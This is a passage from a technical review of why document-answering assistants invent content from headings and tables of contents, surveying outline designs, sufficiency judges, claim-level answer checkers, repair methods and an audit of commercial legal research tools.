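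| Index server | Nothing until it requests a section | An answer without the text, because it can fetch section 4 | The first request returns all five headings |
| Marked outline | All five headings, with 1, 4 and 5 marked "text not supplied" | Mistaking a heading for a loaded section | The model ignores the marks |

The scoped table is the easiest to add to an existing system because the software only has to filter the table of contents after each search. In a long conversation, the software may drop the text of old sections to save space but keep their headings in the history, so the model again sees headings without their text. In a company system, the filter should also apply each user's access rights. HackerNoon points out that retrieval indexes often leave titles and headings outside those controls. Even with a perfect filter, the assistant can no longer tell the user to look in section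 4 if the search didn't return that section.

Chudinov proposes the chunk-built outline under the name "Content-First Assembly" but has not tested it. The outline can still describe absent text, though he says this is impossible, because a chunk with only one paragraph of section 3 carries the heading of the whole section. A model could write a narrower heading for each chunk, but some might be wrong.

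Of the four designs, only an index server can enable the model to answer correctly about the missing section. But if the server starts by returning an outline, the model has five headings and no text. Software can reject any answer until the model has fetched something, but the model could fetch section 2 and still make up section 4. A safer server accepts keywords or an address and returns body text. It should also report plainly when it finds nothing, because an empty reply leaves the model to guess.

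With the marked outline, the assistant can still direct the user to section 4. Section 3 needs its own mark, "first half only". Nobody has tested this design with a table of contents, but there is some evidence on whether marking a gap helps.

### Whether models notice gaps

Marking gaps is worthwhile only if models overlook unmarked ones. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. A model with a full outline and a partial document has to make a similar comparison.

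The score, called F1, combines the share of listed lines that were really missing with the share of missing lines that the model listed, and has a maximum of 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on code changes. Models were much better at spotting additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines into the poems instead of deleting them, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5.

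They then put a mark at each gap, either ten underscores or the words "missing line".

| Model | No mark | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

Words worked better than blanks for all three models, so "text not supplied" is probably a better mark than a dash. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention mechanism, which relates each position in the input to others, has nothing to connect to where text is absent. The improvement from adding marks fits that explanation, but marks also make the task easier, because they show where a line is missing and the model can then copy the matching line from the original. The gains therefore do not show that marks would stop a model from inventing a section it has never seen. Fu and colleagues report no error bars.

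Claude scored 78.8 on a set of poems when the instructions came before the texts and 66.1 when they came after, so developers should probably explain the marks in an outline before the outline itself. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If the same is true of sections, an assistant that has loaded nearly the whole manual may be the most likely to overlook the one section it lacks.

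A short program could solve the *AbsenceBench* task perfectly. Retrieval software could write the marks in an outline just as easily.

### Annotating what a document leaves out

An informal test published in January 2026 counted abstentions, which makes it closer to a document assistant's task. A developer used an AI model to help write a fake paper on marine bioluminescence with 39 deliberate ambiguities, then asked six models the same eight questions about it. An annotated version stated what was missing, for example by adding "exact count not specified" after "several researchers".

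With the annotations, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of correct abstention rose from 75% to 100%, and GPT-5 mini's from 81% to 100%. The other four models, three from the Claude 4.5 generation and Gemini 3 Pro, abstained correctly without them. One question asked about three success criteria that the paper mentioned but never listed. Gemini 3 Flash took three items from a nearby list of methods and presented them as the criteria.

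Asking the two weaker models to abstain when uncertain also fixed their answers to that question, without any annotations. The test had eight questions, and the annotations improved each model's result by the equivalent of two questions at most. The test therefore gives little reason to annotate a whole document when a line in the prompt might work as well. Annotations do have the practical advantage of staying with the document when someone else writes the prompt.

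### When the search returns a contents page

A model can also receive an outline by accident. If the software splits a manual into chunks without treating the contents page separately, that page becomes a chunk too. It matches a question about the backup battery because it contains the words "Backup battery", but it doesn't contain the answer.

Researchers call passages like this distracting. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which distracting passages made answers worse but random ones did not. It also confirms an earlier finding that irrelevant passages from strong search systems are more distracting than those from weak ones, so a better search component may make the problem worse. A contents page is an extreme case, since it names every topic in the document's own vocabulary and could match almost any question. This is an inference from the general findings, and the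 size of the effect is unknown.

Software can recognise most contents pages when it splits the document, because nearly every line is a heading or ends in a page number. It can keep them for navigation and exclude them from the text it gives the answering model. Lists of figures, back-of-book indexes and website menus need the same treatment. A minimum relevance score would not remove these pages, because they are relevant to the question, so the software has to check whether the text contains an answer.

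### Judging whether the text is sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed such a check in *Sufficient Context*. They call text sufficient if someone could use it to give a plausible answer to the question. The answer does not have to be true, and the judge does not have to know it in advance. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

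Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each text was sufficient to answer its question. The prompt told it to break the question into smaller ones, answer those from the text, and then decide. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 question-and-text pairs when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87% without the example. A smaller model called FLAMe reached 88%. It read the text in pieces of 1,600 tokens and accepted the whole if any piece was sufficient, so it could miss an answer spread across two pieces.

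The judge's published scores imply that it rejected four of 62 sufficient texts and accepted four of 53 insufficient ones. A document assistant that abstained whenever the judge rejected the text would refuse about 6% of answerable questions. It would pass about 8% of out-of-scope questions to the answering model, which might still abstain. These estimates are rough, and none of the pairs was designed to test headings. A contents page should fail the check for the battery question, because it gives no duration. List questions are riskier, because a judge could easily accept five subheadings as a full answer to "What are the five binding forms?"

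### What models do with insufficient text

Joren and colleagues also tested how five models answered questions with human-labelled text.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
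| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

Every model abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient text, but Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer to four in ten. Claude made few errors when it had the text it needed, so checking whether the text is sufficient could prevent most of its mistakes. Gemma was wrong on a quarter of the questions even with sufficient text, and this check cannot prevent those errors.

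In the same study, adding retrieved text cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate from 100% to 18.6%, Claude's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. This compares retrieved text with no text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of insufficient text, for which the table above is better evidence. Gemini's 100% rate without text comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts. The retrieved text was sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so even a perfect assistant would abstain much less often once it had that text.

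Raising the text limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens barely changed the share of questions with sufficient text in any of the three datasets. If the answer is in section 4 and the search misses it, adding more of sections 2 and 3 will not help.

### Answering selectively

The simplest filter would block every answer when the text is insufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues rejected it because models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of these correct answers came from the model's training, some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some combined partial text with outside knowledge.

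A softer filter combines the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, to predict whether the answer is a hallucination. A developer sets the threshold for abstaining. With a stricter threshold, the model answers fewer questions, but a larger share of its answers are correct.

Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy by 2–10% on the questions the model answered, compared with using the model's confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia-based questions, when the threshold was strict. It exceeded 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same set when the model answered about 70% of questions. On Musique, a harder set that requires several facts per question, the label did not improve Gemma's accuracy.

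A document assistant should use the simple filter. If the battery section is missing and the model correctly guesses 24 hours, Joren and colleagues would count the answer as a success, but it is still a fabrication. The softer filter may let that answer through if the model is confident.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train a model to abstain when the text was insufficient. They took 2,000 HotpotQA examples and changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient text. After training, the Mistral model abstained on 2% of questions, down from 9.2%. This may be because only about 44% of the source set had sufficient text, so the model was probably still trained on roughly 700 examples that gave an answer without support.

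### Input length and temperature

Filtering also shortens the input, which may reduce fabrication by itself. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on documents he generated from a database of invented facts, so he knew exactly what each document contained. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, and others about details missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the error rate on these two kinds of question.

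The table gives each model's lowest rate at any temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

Fabrication usually rose with length, but the choice of model mattered more. The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions at 32,000 tokens. Roig stresses that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but he tested only 11 models at that length, including just one of the five that had stayed below 10% at 128,000. GLM 4.6 was among the better models at every length except the longest, so a developer should test a model at the length the assistant will use.

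Input length alone seems unlikely to explain why Opus went from 18 abstentions to none in Chudinov's experiment. His full table of contents made the input longer as well as adding headings, but even at 20 tokens per heading, 1,300 headings would add only about 26,000 tokens to the 32,000 or so that he had loaded. Roig's better models changed by only a few percentage points over a much larger increase, although Roig did not test any Claude models.

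In Roig's study, the ability to find facts was separate from the ability to avoid inventing them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, but their lowest fabrication rates were 49.5% and 3.4%, respectively. They would have scored nearly the same on a test with only answerable questions.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, had a smaller effect. Roig tried 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Zero gave the lowest fabrication in 42 of 90 comparisons, nearly twice as many as chance would predict, which suggests that it is a reasonable default for limiting fabrication. One of the three higher settings did best in the other 48, which Roig takes as evidence against always using zero. But if temperature made no difference, a higher setting should have done best about 68 times.

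With long inputs, a temperature of zero also made models more likely to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this on 2.59% of questions with a temperature of zero and 0.05% with a temperature of one.

### What is lost by hiding headings

Headings help a system find the right text, so removing them can cause the gaps that lead to fabrication. The benefit of headings may be small, as in the test by Zhuang and colleagues, but it can be larger when a system builds its whole search around an outline.

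Corpus2Skill, a system by Sun, Wei and Hsieh (2026), arranges a document collection into a tree of topics before anyone asks a question. An agent starts from an overview, follows increasingly detailed summaries down to single documents, and goes back if a branch is unhelpful. On WixQA, a customer-support benchmark, the system scored better on every quality measure than a search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning, an earlier tree-based system called RAPTOR, and an agent that searches repeatedly. A wider comparison on ten datasets showed that this kind of navigation cannot replace ordinary search everywhere.

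The agent in Corpus2Skill sees summaries of documents it has not opened, which is the situation Chudinov warns about. Better navigation makes the agent more likely to open the right document, but it also gives the agent more material for a convincing guess if it stops too early. The benchmark results do not separate these two effects.

### How Chudinov's index server finds a section

Chudinov's index server keeps the document's structure out of the model's initial input and uses it to choose what to fetch. He explains on HackerNoon that every piece of the document has an address. "2.5.3" returns a section's heading and first paragraph, and "2.5.3/all" also returns everything below it.

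The 14 indices contain 396 entries, each linking keywords to sections in the order to read them. For "delegate", the server fetches the definition in section 2.7.4, then the constraints under 2.7.4.3, then an entry in Annex A.7. The server also sorts questions by type (what, why, how, when or where), because a question about why a rule exists needs different sections from one about how to write it.

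When several entries match, the server ranks their sections with a formula:

priority = 30 × index weight + 10 × order − 15 × type match + penalties

The server puts sections with lower scores first. Suppose two sections each have an index weight of 1 and no penalties. A definition listed first that doesn't match the question type scores 30 + 10 = 40. A constraint listed second that matches it scores 30 + 20 − 15 = 35, so the server puts the constraint ahead of the definition.

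If the result is too long, the server drops less important sections first and protects definitions. It also favours paragraphs that contain "must" over those that contain "may", which could remove exceptions to a rule. For example, it could keep a paragraph saying that users must replace a battery every year but drop one saying that they may wait longer in certain conditions. The model's answer would then match the loaded text but still mislead the user.

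The same question always produces the same reading plan, so an auditor can see which sections the model received and why. This is an advantage over a system that puts a long outline and loosely related chunks into one input.

### The 246-question benchmark

For his earlier benchmark on the E.L.I.A. specification, Chudinov wrote 246 questions and compared the index server with a model that had the whole document in its input.

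| Question type | Questions | Failed with the whole document | Failed with the index server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 82 | 27% | 0% |
| Connecting distant sections | 74 | 53% | 0% |
| Abstract | 45 | 0% | 0% |
| Rules and requirements | 45 | 43% | 0% |

He gives the overall failure rate with the whole document as 30% in his results and 28% in his introduction, but the rates in the table imply 33%. The server also used about 2,000–4,000 tokens per question instead of 178,000.

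The comparison does not isolate the effect of the server, because the tests used different models. Chudinov lists Claude Sonnet 4 for the whole-document tests, and Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 for the server tests. His table of models gives server results only for subsets of 36 and 10 questions, so the table does not show which model scored 100% on the full set. He took some precautions, such as writing all the questions before the benchmark runs, repeating each question five times and scoring answers in a separate session. However, he wrote the questions himself, and no independent group has checked the scores, as with the heading experiment.

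The benchmark also cannot show whether a model with the server would abstain if a section were missing. When the model had the whole document, its failures were over-abstentions, which the server reduced.

Results on a development set of only ten questions suggest that most of the gain came from careful indexing. Accuracy was about 70% with simple text search, 87% with the first indices, 95% after Chudinov added links between related sections and 100% after he adjusted the ranking. He estimates that an expert needs 20–30 hours to build the indices for the first document of each type, and less for later ones. The method also needs consistent numbering and explicit cross-references, so it would suit a technical standard much better than a folder of meeting notes.

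### Separating navigation from answering

A developer may be able to keep both useful headings and a safe input by using two models. The first could see the full outline and choose which sections to open, and the second could answer from their text alone. In the battery example, the first model would see all five headings and choose section 4, and the second would receive the question and the text of that section. If the first model chose section 2 by mistake, the second would have no heading about batteries to base an answer on, much as with a scoped table.

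This design is untested and requires an extra model call. It can also fail if the first model passes on notes, because a remark such as "section 4 gives the 24-hour battery life" would reach the second model as if it were evidence. The first model should therefore return only section numbers, and the software should fetch the text itself.

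## Tests of checking answers against the retrieved text

Software can also compare a finished answer with the loaded text before the user sees it, which could back up any of the earlier defences. The evidence in this section is indirect, because no known test measures how well a checker catches fabrications based on headings.

On HackerNoon, Chudinov proposes three checks but reports no accuracy figures for them. In order of increasing computation, they compare the sections the answer cites with those retrieved, look for the answer's terms in the retrieved text, and use a second model to judge whether the text supports each claim. If the prompt requires quotations, software can also search the text for them, which takes little computation.

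### Four checks on one invented answer

In the cold-storage manual example, section 2 and the first half of section 3 are loaded. Suppose section 2 includes the text "Test the alarm every 24 hours. If the power fails, see section 4, Backup battery." A user asks how long the battery lasts, and the model replies, "The backup battery lasts 24 hours (section 4)."

| Check | What the software compares | Result for this answer | How a similar fabrication could pass |
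|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Cited sections with retrieved sections | Fails, because section 4 is not loaded | The model cites section 2 instead |
| Quotation | Quoted words with the body text | Fails, because the answer quotes nothing | The model quotes "Test the alarm every 24 hours" |
| Term | Distinctive terms with the body text | Passes, because section 2 contains "Backup battery" and "24 hours" | As here |
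| Claim | Each claim with what the body text says | Should fail, because no sentence gives the battery's life | The checker takes the testing interval for the battery's life |

### Why the table of contents is the wrong reference

The battery answer and the boolean answer would both pass if the software compared their citations with the table of contents. The software should instead compare citations with a record of the text it gave the model, including where a truncated section stops.

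Chudinov argues that ordinary RAG systems cannot check answers in this way, because their input mixes metadata and text fragments with no clear boundary. But the software assembles that input, so it can record which parts are body text.

Text that a model has loaded and cited may still not support its claim. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a similar check on explanations of credit card recommendations. The models received structured data with an identifier for every item and had to cite the items behind each claim. Across 150 explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited a nonexistent item once and GPT-4o-mini six times. But Sonnet also made 985 errors in which a claim cited the wrong type of item, such as a comparison of cards that did not cite the data on which card wins.

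Not all of these errors made the explanation false, because Gupta's rules are strict and apply to one kind of structured data. The check also covered only the facts a model listed as cited, so it could miss false statements elsewhere in the prose. A document assistant should therefore reject factual sentences without a citation.

### Matching terms and quotations

A term check would probably catch the fabricated answer about boolean values, because the bytes 0x00 and 0x01 are not in the headings and are unlikely to be in the loaded chapters. Chudinov collected about 60 fabricated terms from eight models, and several models often invented the same ones. A developer could also keep a list of such terms and flag them in answers.

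Answers that restate a heading are harder to catch. If the software counts headings as text, "Records are immutable" passes the term check because both terms appear in the heading "Immutable records". Excluding headings helps, but a cross-reference in the body text can contain the same words, as in section 2 of the manual. A term check can also flag a correct answer that uses a synonym.

A quotation check has fewer false alarms if the model must copy a sentence exactly. The software should ignore differences in line breaks and quotation marks, but not in numbers or words such as "not". But comparing numbers too strictly can also cause false alarms. In a small study by Gupta, three people accepted values that the software had rejected mainly because it treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different. The software should also require a full sentence, since a two-word quotation could appear in almost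 any text.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, tested how well simple matching works. Their program looked for an answer's values in the source, allowed near matches and checked the arithmetic. They ran it on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages.

The scores here are AUROCs, meaning the probability that a method rates a random answer containing a fabrication as riskier than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Matching scored 0.64 overall and only about 0.57 on question answering and summaries, the two tasks closest to a document assistant's. Two language models used as judges scored about 0.85 overall. Averaging the matching score with a judge's score did not improve on the judge alone.

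Răduță and colleagues work for FlowX.AI, which sells such systems, but this result does not favour the matching method they promote. They matched short values rather than full quotations, so the figures may not apply to a quotation check.

### How claim-level checkers work

A claim-level checker works in three steps. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a typical one:

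1. A program splits the answer into single factual claims.
2. A search pairs each claim with the source text that shares its most distinctive words.
3. A language model, Qwen 2.5 32B, judges whether the source supports the claim. The support score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.6, the support score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Mulakkayala and colleagues flagged any claim scoring below 0.5. They gave the judge the full source as well as the paired passage, so a poor match in the second step is less likely to cause a false alarm.

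*GSAR* (2026) describes two other checkers that vary these steps. RAGAS reports the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports, while HHEM, a trained classifier, gives a single yes-or-no label. Blocking individual unsupported claims is safer than requiring a minimum share of supported statements, because a long answer can meet the minimum and still contain a fabrication.

*CLAIMGATE* (2026), which checks spoken legal and clinical claims, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not covered. Most fabrications based on headings belong under "not covered", because the loaded text doesn't address them. A checker that looks only for contradictions would miss them. *HalluGuard* (2025) generates plausible claims that the supplied text cannot verify, which are a reasonable stand-in for invented sections. To build a dataset of supported claims, *InFi-Check* (2026) has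 models find the source sentences behind each claim and has three models vote on whether those sentences are enough to support it.

The checker must not receive headings as evidence, because it could accept five subheadings as support for "the five binding forms", just as a judge of sufficiency could. For the same reason, the software should remove contents pages and model-written summaries from the evidence. However, a sentence such as "It sounds after ten minutes" may be unclear without the heading "Temperature alarms". A developer could show the checker the headings of loaded sections as labels and tell it not to count them as support, but this is untested.

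### Measured accuracy

The figures below are AUROC scores. The last three rows come from *Deepchecks* (2026), a comparison by the vendor of the winning tool.

| Checker | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | RAGTruth, whole answers | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | RAGTruth, whole answers | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | RAGTruth, single claims | 0.88 |
| Deepchecks | TRUE / SQuAD / PubmedQA | 0.86 / 0.92 / 0.84 |
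| RAGAS with GPT-4o | TRUE / SQuAD / PubmedQA | 0.65 / 0.83 / 0.80 |
| LangSmith with GPT-4o | TRUE / SQuAD / PubmedQA | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.78 |

The score for RAGAS ranges from 0.65 to 0.83 depending on the test, so a published score may not hold for a developer's own documents. Part of the variation may come from how researchers made the false answers. GPT-4 wrote those in the SQuAD test, whereas the TRUE collection combines 11 datasets that people labelled.

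A good AUROC does not guarantee good decisions, because a developer still has to choose a threshold. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared their checker's decisions with human labels on 6,921 claims. At a threshold of 0.5, the checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims but also flagged 27% of the other claims, so 60% of its flags were wrong. At 0.9, it caught 91%, but two in three flags were wrong. At 0.5, it flagged half of all claims in question answering and a third of those in summaries, so a threshold chosen on summaries could be too strict for an assistant that answers questions about documents.

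The claims came from answers that a separate detector had marked as suspect, so they may be harder to judge than average. RAGTruth's answers also come from older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer models' fabrications may be easier or harder to spot.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 claims

As an illustration, suppose a checker examines 1,000 claims, 200 of which are fabricated. It catches 80% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of the sound claims. The last column gives the counts that Mulakkayala and colleagues measured, or values calculated from them.

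| | Illustrative | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 6,921 |
| Unsupported claims | 200 | 1,206 |
| Unsupported and flagged | 160 | 1,035 |
| Unsupported and passed | 40 | 171 |
| Sound but flagged | 80 | 1,549 |
| All passed claims | 760 | 4,337 |
| Unsupported share of passed claims | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Sound share of flagged claims | 33% | 60% |

In the illustrative case, the checker passes 720 sound claims and 40 fabrications, reducing the fabricated share from 20% to 5.3%. But users usually see several claims at once. If errors were independent, an answer with five passed claims would have a 24% chance of containing at least one fabrication. Fabrications probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower that figure.

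How often a flag is correct also depends on the earlier defences. If a scoped table of contents reduced the number of fabricated claims from 200 to 20, the same checker would catch 16 and miss four. It would also flag 98 of the 980 sound claims, so 86% of its flags would be false alarms. A system that withheld every flagged claim would let few fabrications reach users, but it would remove about six sound claims for every fabricated one.

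### Citations that match text the model did not use

A model can write a claim from memory and then look for a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalisation. It distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source also influenced what the model wrote.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model answered each question from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, left the original source in place, and asked the question again.

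In one example, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. After the researchers added four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9–15% of cited sentences switched to the altered passage, compared with 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The model would have repeated its first answer exactly without the added words, so they must have caused the switch.

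The 2024 work reported a rate of 57% for a similar test on Command R+, a larger model. That work counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Khan and Bhuyan also found that three search agents trained to give correct answers cited no more faithfully than the model they were built from.

The switch does not prove that the model ignored the first passage. As Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge, the altered passage does contain the words, so the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages. In either case, a shared phrase can lead the model to cite a passage. In the battery example, the model could invent a life of 24 hours and cite section 2 because the same words appear there. The answer would pass both the citation and term checks, so only the claim-level check could catch the error.

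A claim is not a fabrication if a retrieved sentence supports it, even if the model wrote the claim from memory. But the agreement may be a coincidence, and the model could fail on the next document that departs from convention. Developers can test whether an answer depends on the retrieved text by changing a fact in the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Summaries of topics the documents do not cover

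*From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024; published at the NAACL conference in 2025) asked models to summarise what a set of documents said about a topic. In 250 cases, the topic fitted the general theme but did not appear in the documents. The models were told to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing relevant. This resembles asking a model about a section when it has only the heading, although the topic came from the question and not from an outline.

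Llama 3.1 70B did best, abstaining in 71% of cases on news articles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst, abstaining in only 21% of cases on conversations. GPT-4o wrote a summary of the absent topic in up to 44% of cases. The models generally abstained less often as the number of documents rose. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better.

The researchers also tried simple filters on finished summaries, but only for topics that the documents covered. The filters kept the first five points or removed points that were off topic, repetitive or paraphrases of the topic. None changed the average F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage, by more than three percentage points.

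For GPT-4o on news, keeping five points reduced the share of incorrect points by 6.1 percentage points but also reduced coverage by 4.7 percentage points. Removing paraphrases of the topic, the filter most relevant to restated headings, reduced the share of incorrect points by only 0.3 percentage points and coverage by 3.1.

These filters would probably do little against fabrications based on headings. None of them compares a point with the documents, so an invented battery life would probably pass because it is on topic, specific and not repetitive. The study also counted correct but irrelevant points as errors. In a manual review of news summaries, outright fabrications made up no more than 9% of any model's errors.

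### After a failed check

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways of repairing 916 suspect answers: deleting flagged claims, replacing them with source text where possible, and having a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the software could delete the claim. Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer contained unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Fall in answers judged unsupported: Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
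|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62% | 39 points | 26 points | 4 points |
| Source text | 72% | 32 points | 22 points | 3 points |
| Rewriting | 79% | 28 points | 21 points | 2 points |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but the effect sizes are unreliable. Gemma labeled more than 94% of answers unsupported under every condition. The software also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that human annotators had marked as clean, because the checker raised many false alarms.

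Deleting an unsupported claim works best when the rest of the answer is still useful. In the battery example it would leave nothing, and in a longer answer it could remove an exception and make the remaining rule misleading. Replacing a claim can also go wrong, as when the software replaced one about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu. For the battery question, it might insert "Test the alarm every 24 hours."

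Abstention avoids these problems but can withhold many good answers. When Răduță and colleagues simulated withholding the half of answers with the lowest matching scores, the share of clean answers among those given rose from 65% to 76%. Their figures imply that more than half of the withheld answers were also clean, a loss that a better checker would reduce.

Fetching the missing section suits fabrications based on headings because the model often cites that section's real number. If the citation check fails on section 4, for example, the software can fetch section 4 and ask the model again. Returning only the error to the model is less promising. When Gupta did this without supplying new data, the share of Sonnet's claims that passed rose only from 52.1% to 54.3%, and the number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. A second attempt brought no clear gain.

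No known experiment compares deleting claims, retrieving again and abstaining on the same answers. An assistant could reasonably fetch the cited section first, if the user has permission to read it, then write a new answer and check it. If the section is unavailable or the new answer also fails, the assistant should abstain. It should delete a claim only if the remaining text still answers the question and keeps any conditions attached to it.

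## Audits of deployed document assistants

Commercial assistants combine several of these defences, such as retrieval, prompts and checks on the finished answer. Audits measure how often users still receive false answers. The evidence in this section is indirect because researchers tested whole products or pipelines and did not vary the headings.

### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. Each tool searches a legal database and answers from what it finds. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

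The researchers registered their questions before running them in spring 2024, so they could not select the ones that made the tools look bad. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or period, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise. The researchers graded every response by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 responses and agreed with the first grades on 85% of them.

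They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition is broader than fabrication because it also counts responses that faithfully repeat an overruled case without inventing anything. "Incomplete" covers refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without citations. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of complete answers |
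|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | About 50% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but only because it gave so few complete answers. It searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, so it often had no answer. About half of the complete answers it did give were hallucinated, which shows that a product can refuse most questions and still be unreliable on the rest.

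Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more room for at least one error.

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. The gap between GPT-4 and the legal research tools does not measure the benefit of retrieval alone, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages abstention, and only the Westlaw tool appeared to run on GPT-4. The rates also don't describe everyday legal work, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to test the publishers' claims.

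### What went wrong in the legal tools

Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare these documents with the answer and infer one or more likely causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (overruled, or from the wrong court or place) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
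| Model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw often retrieved relevant text and then misread it, in several cases reporting the opposite of what a court had decided. Filtering out insufficient text would not prevent such errors, but a groundedness checker might catch them. Lexis+ AI's errors more often began with the search.

Some errors would pass a citation check. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. Ask Practical Law AI applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned, and cited three articles that all discuss the change. One has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. If the software passed that title to the model, the model applied the old standard even though its input showed that Roe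 had been overturned.

Westlaw repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the answer and leaves out cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. Such a filter removes the citation that would have warned the reader but keeps the false statement. A document assistant could have the same problem if it deleted citations to sections outside the loaded text without deleting the claims attached to them.

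### Invented wording under real rule numbers

One Westlaw answer cited a nonexistent paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, claiming that it makes certain deadlines "jurisdictional", meaning that a court cannot waive them. The researchers traced the claim to a 1996 court decision among the search results, so the model had probably attached one document's content to another document's number. Without the list of retrieved documents, an auditor might have mistaken this error for a fabrication based on a heading.

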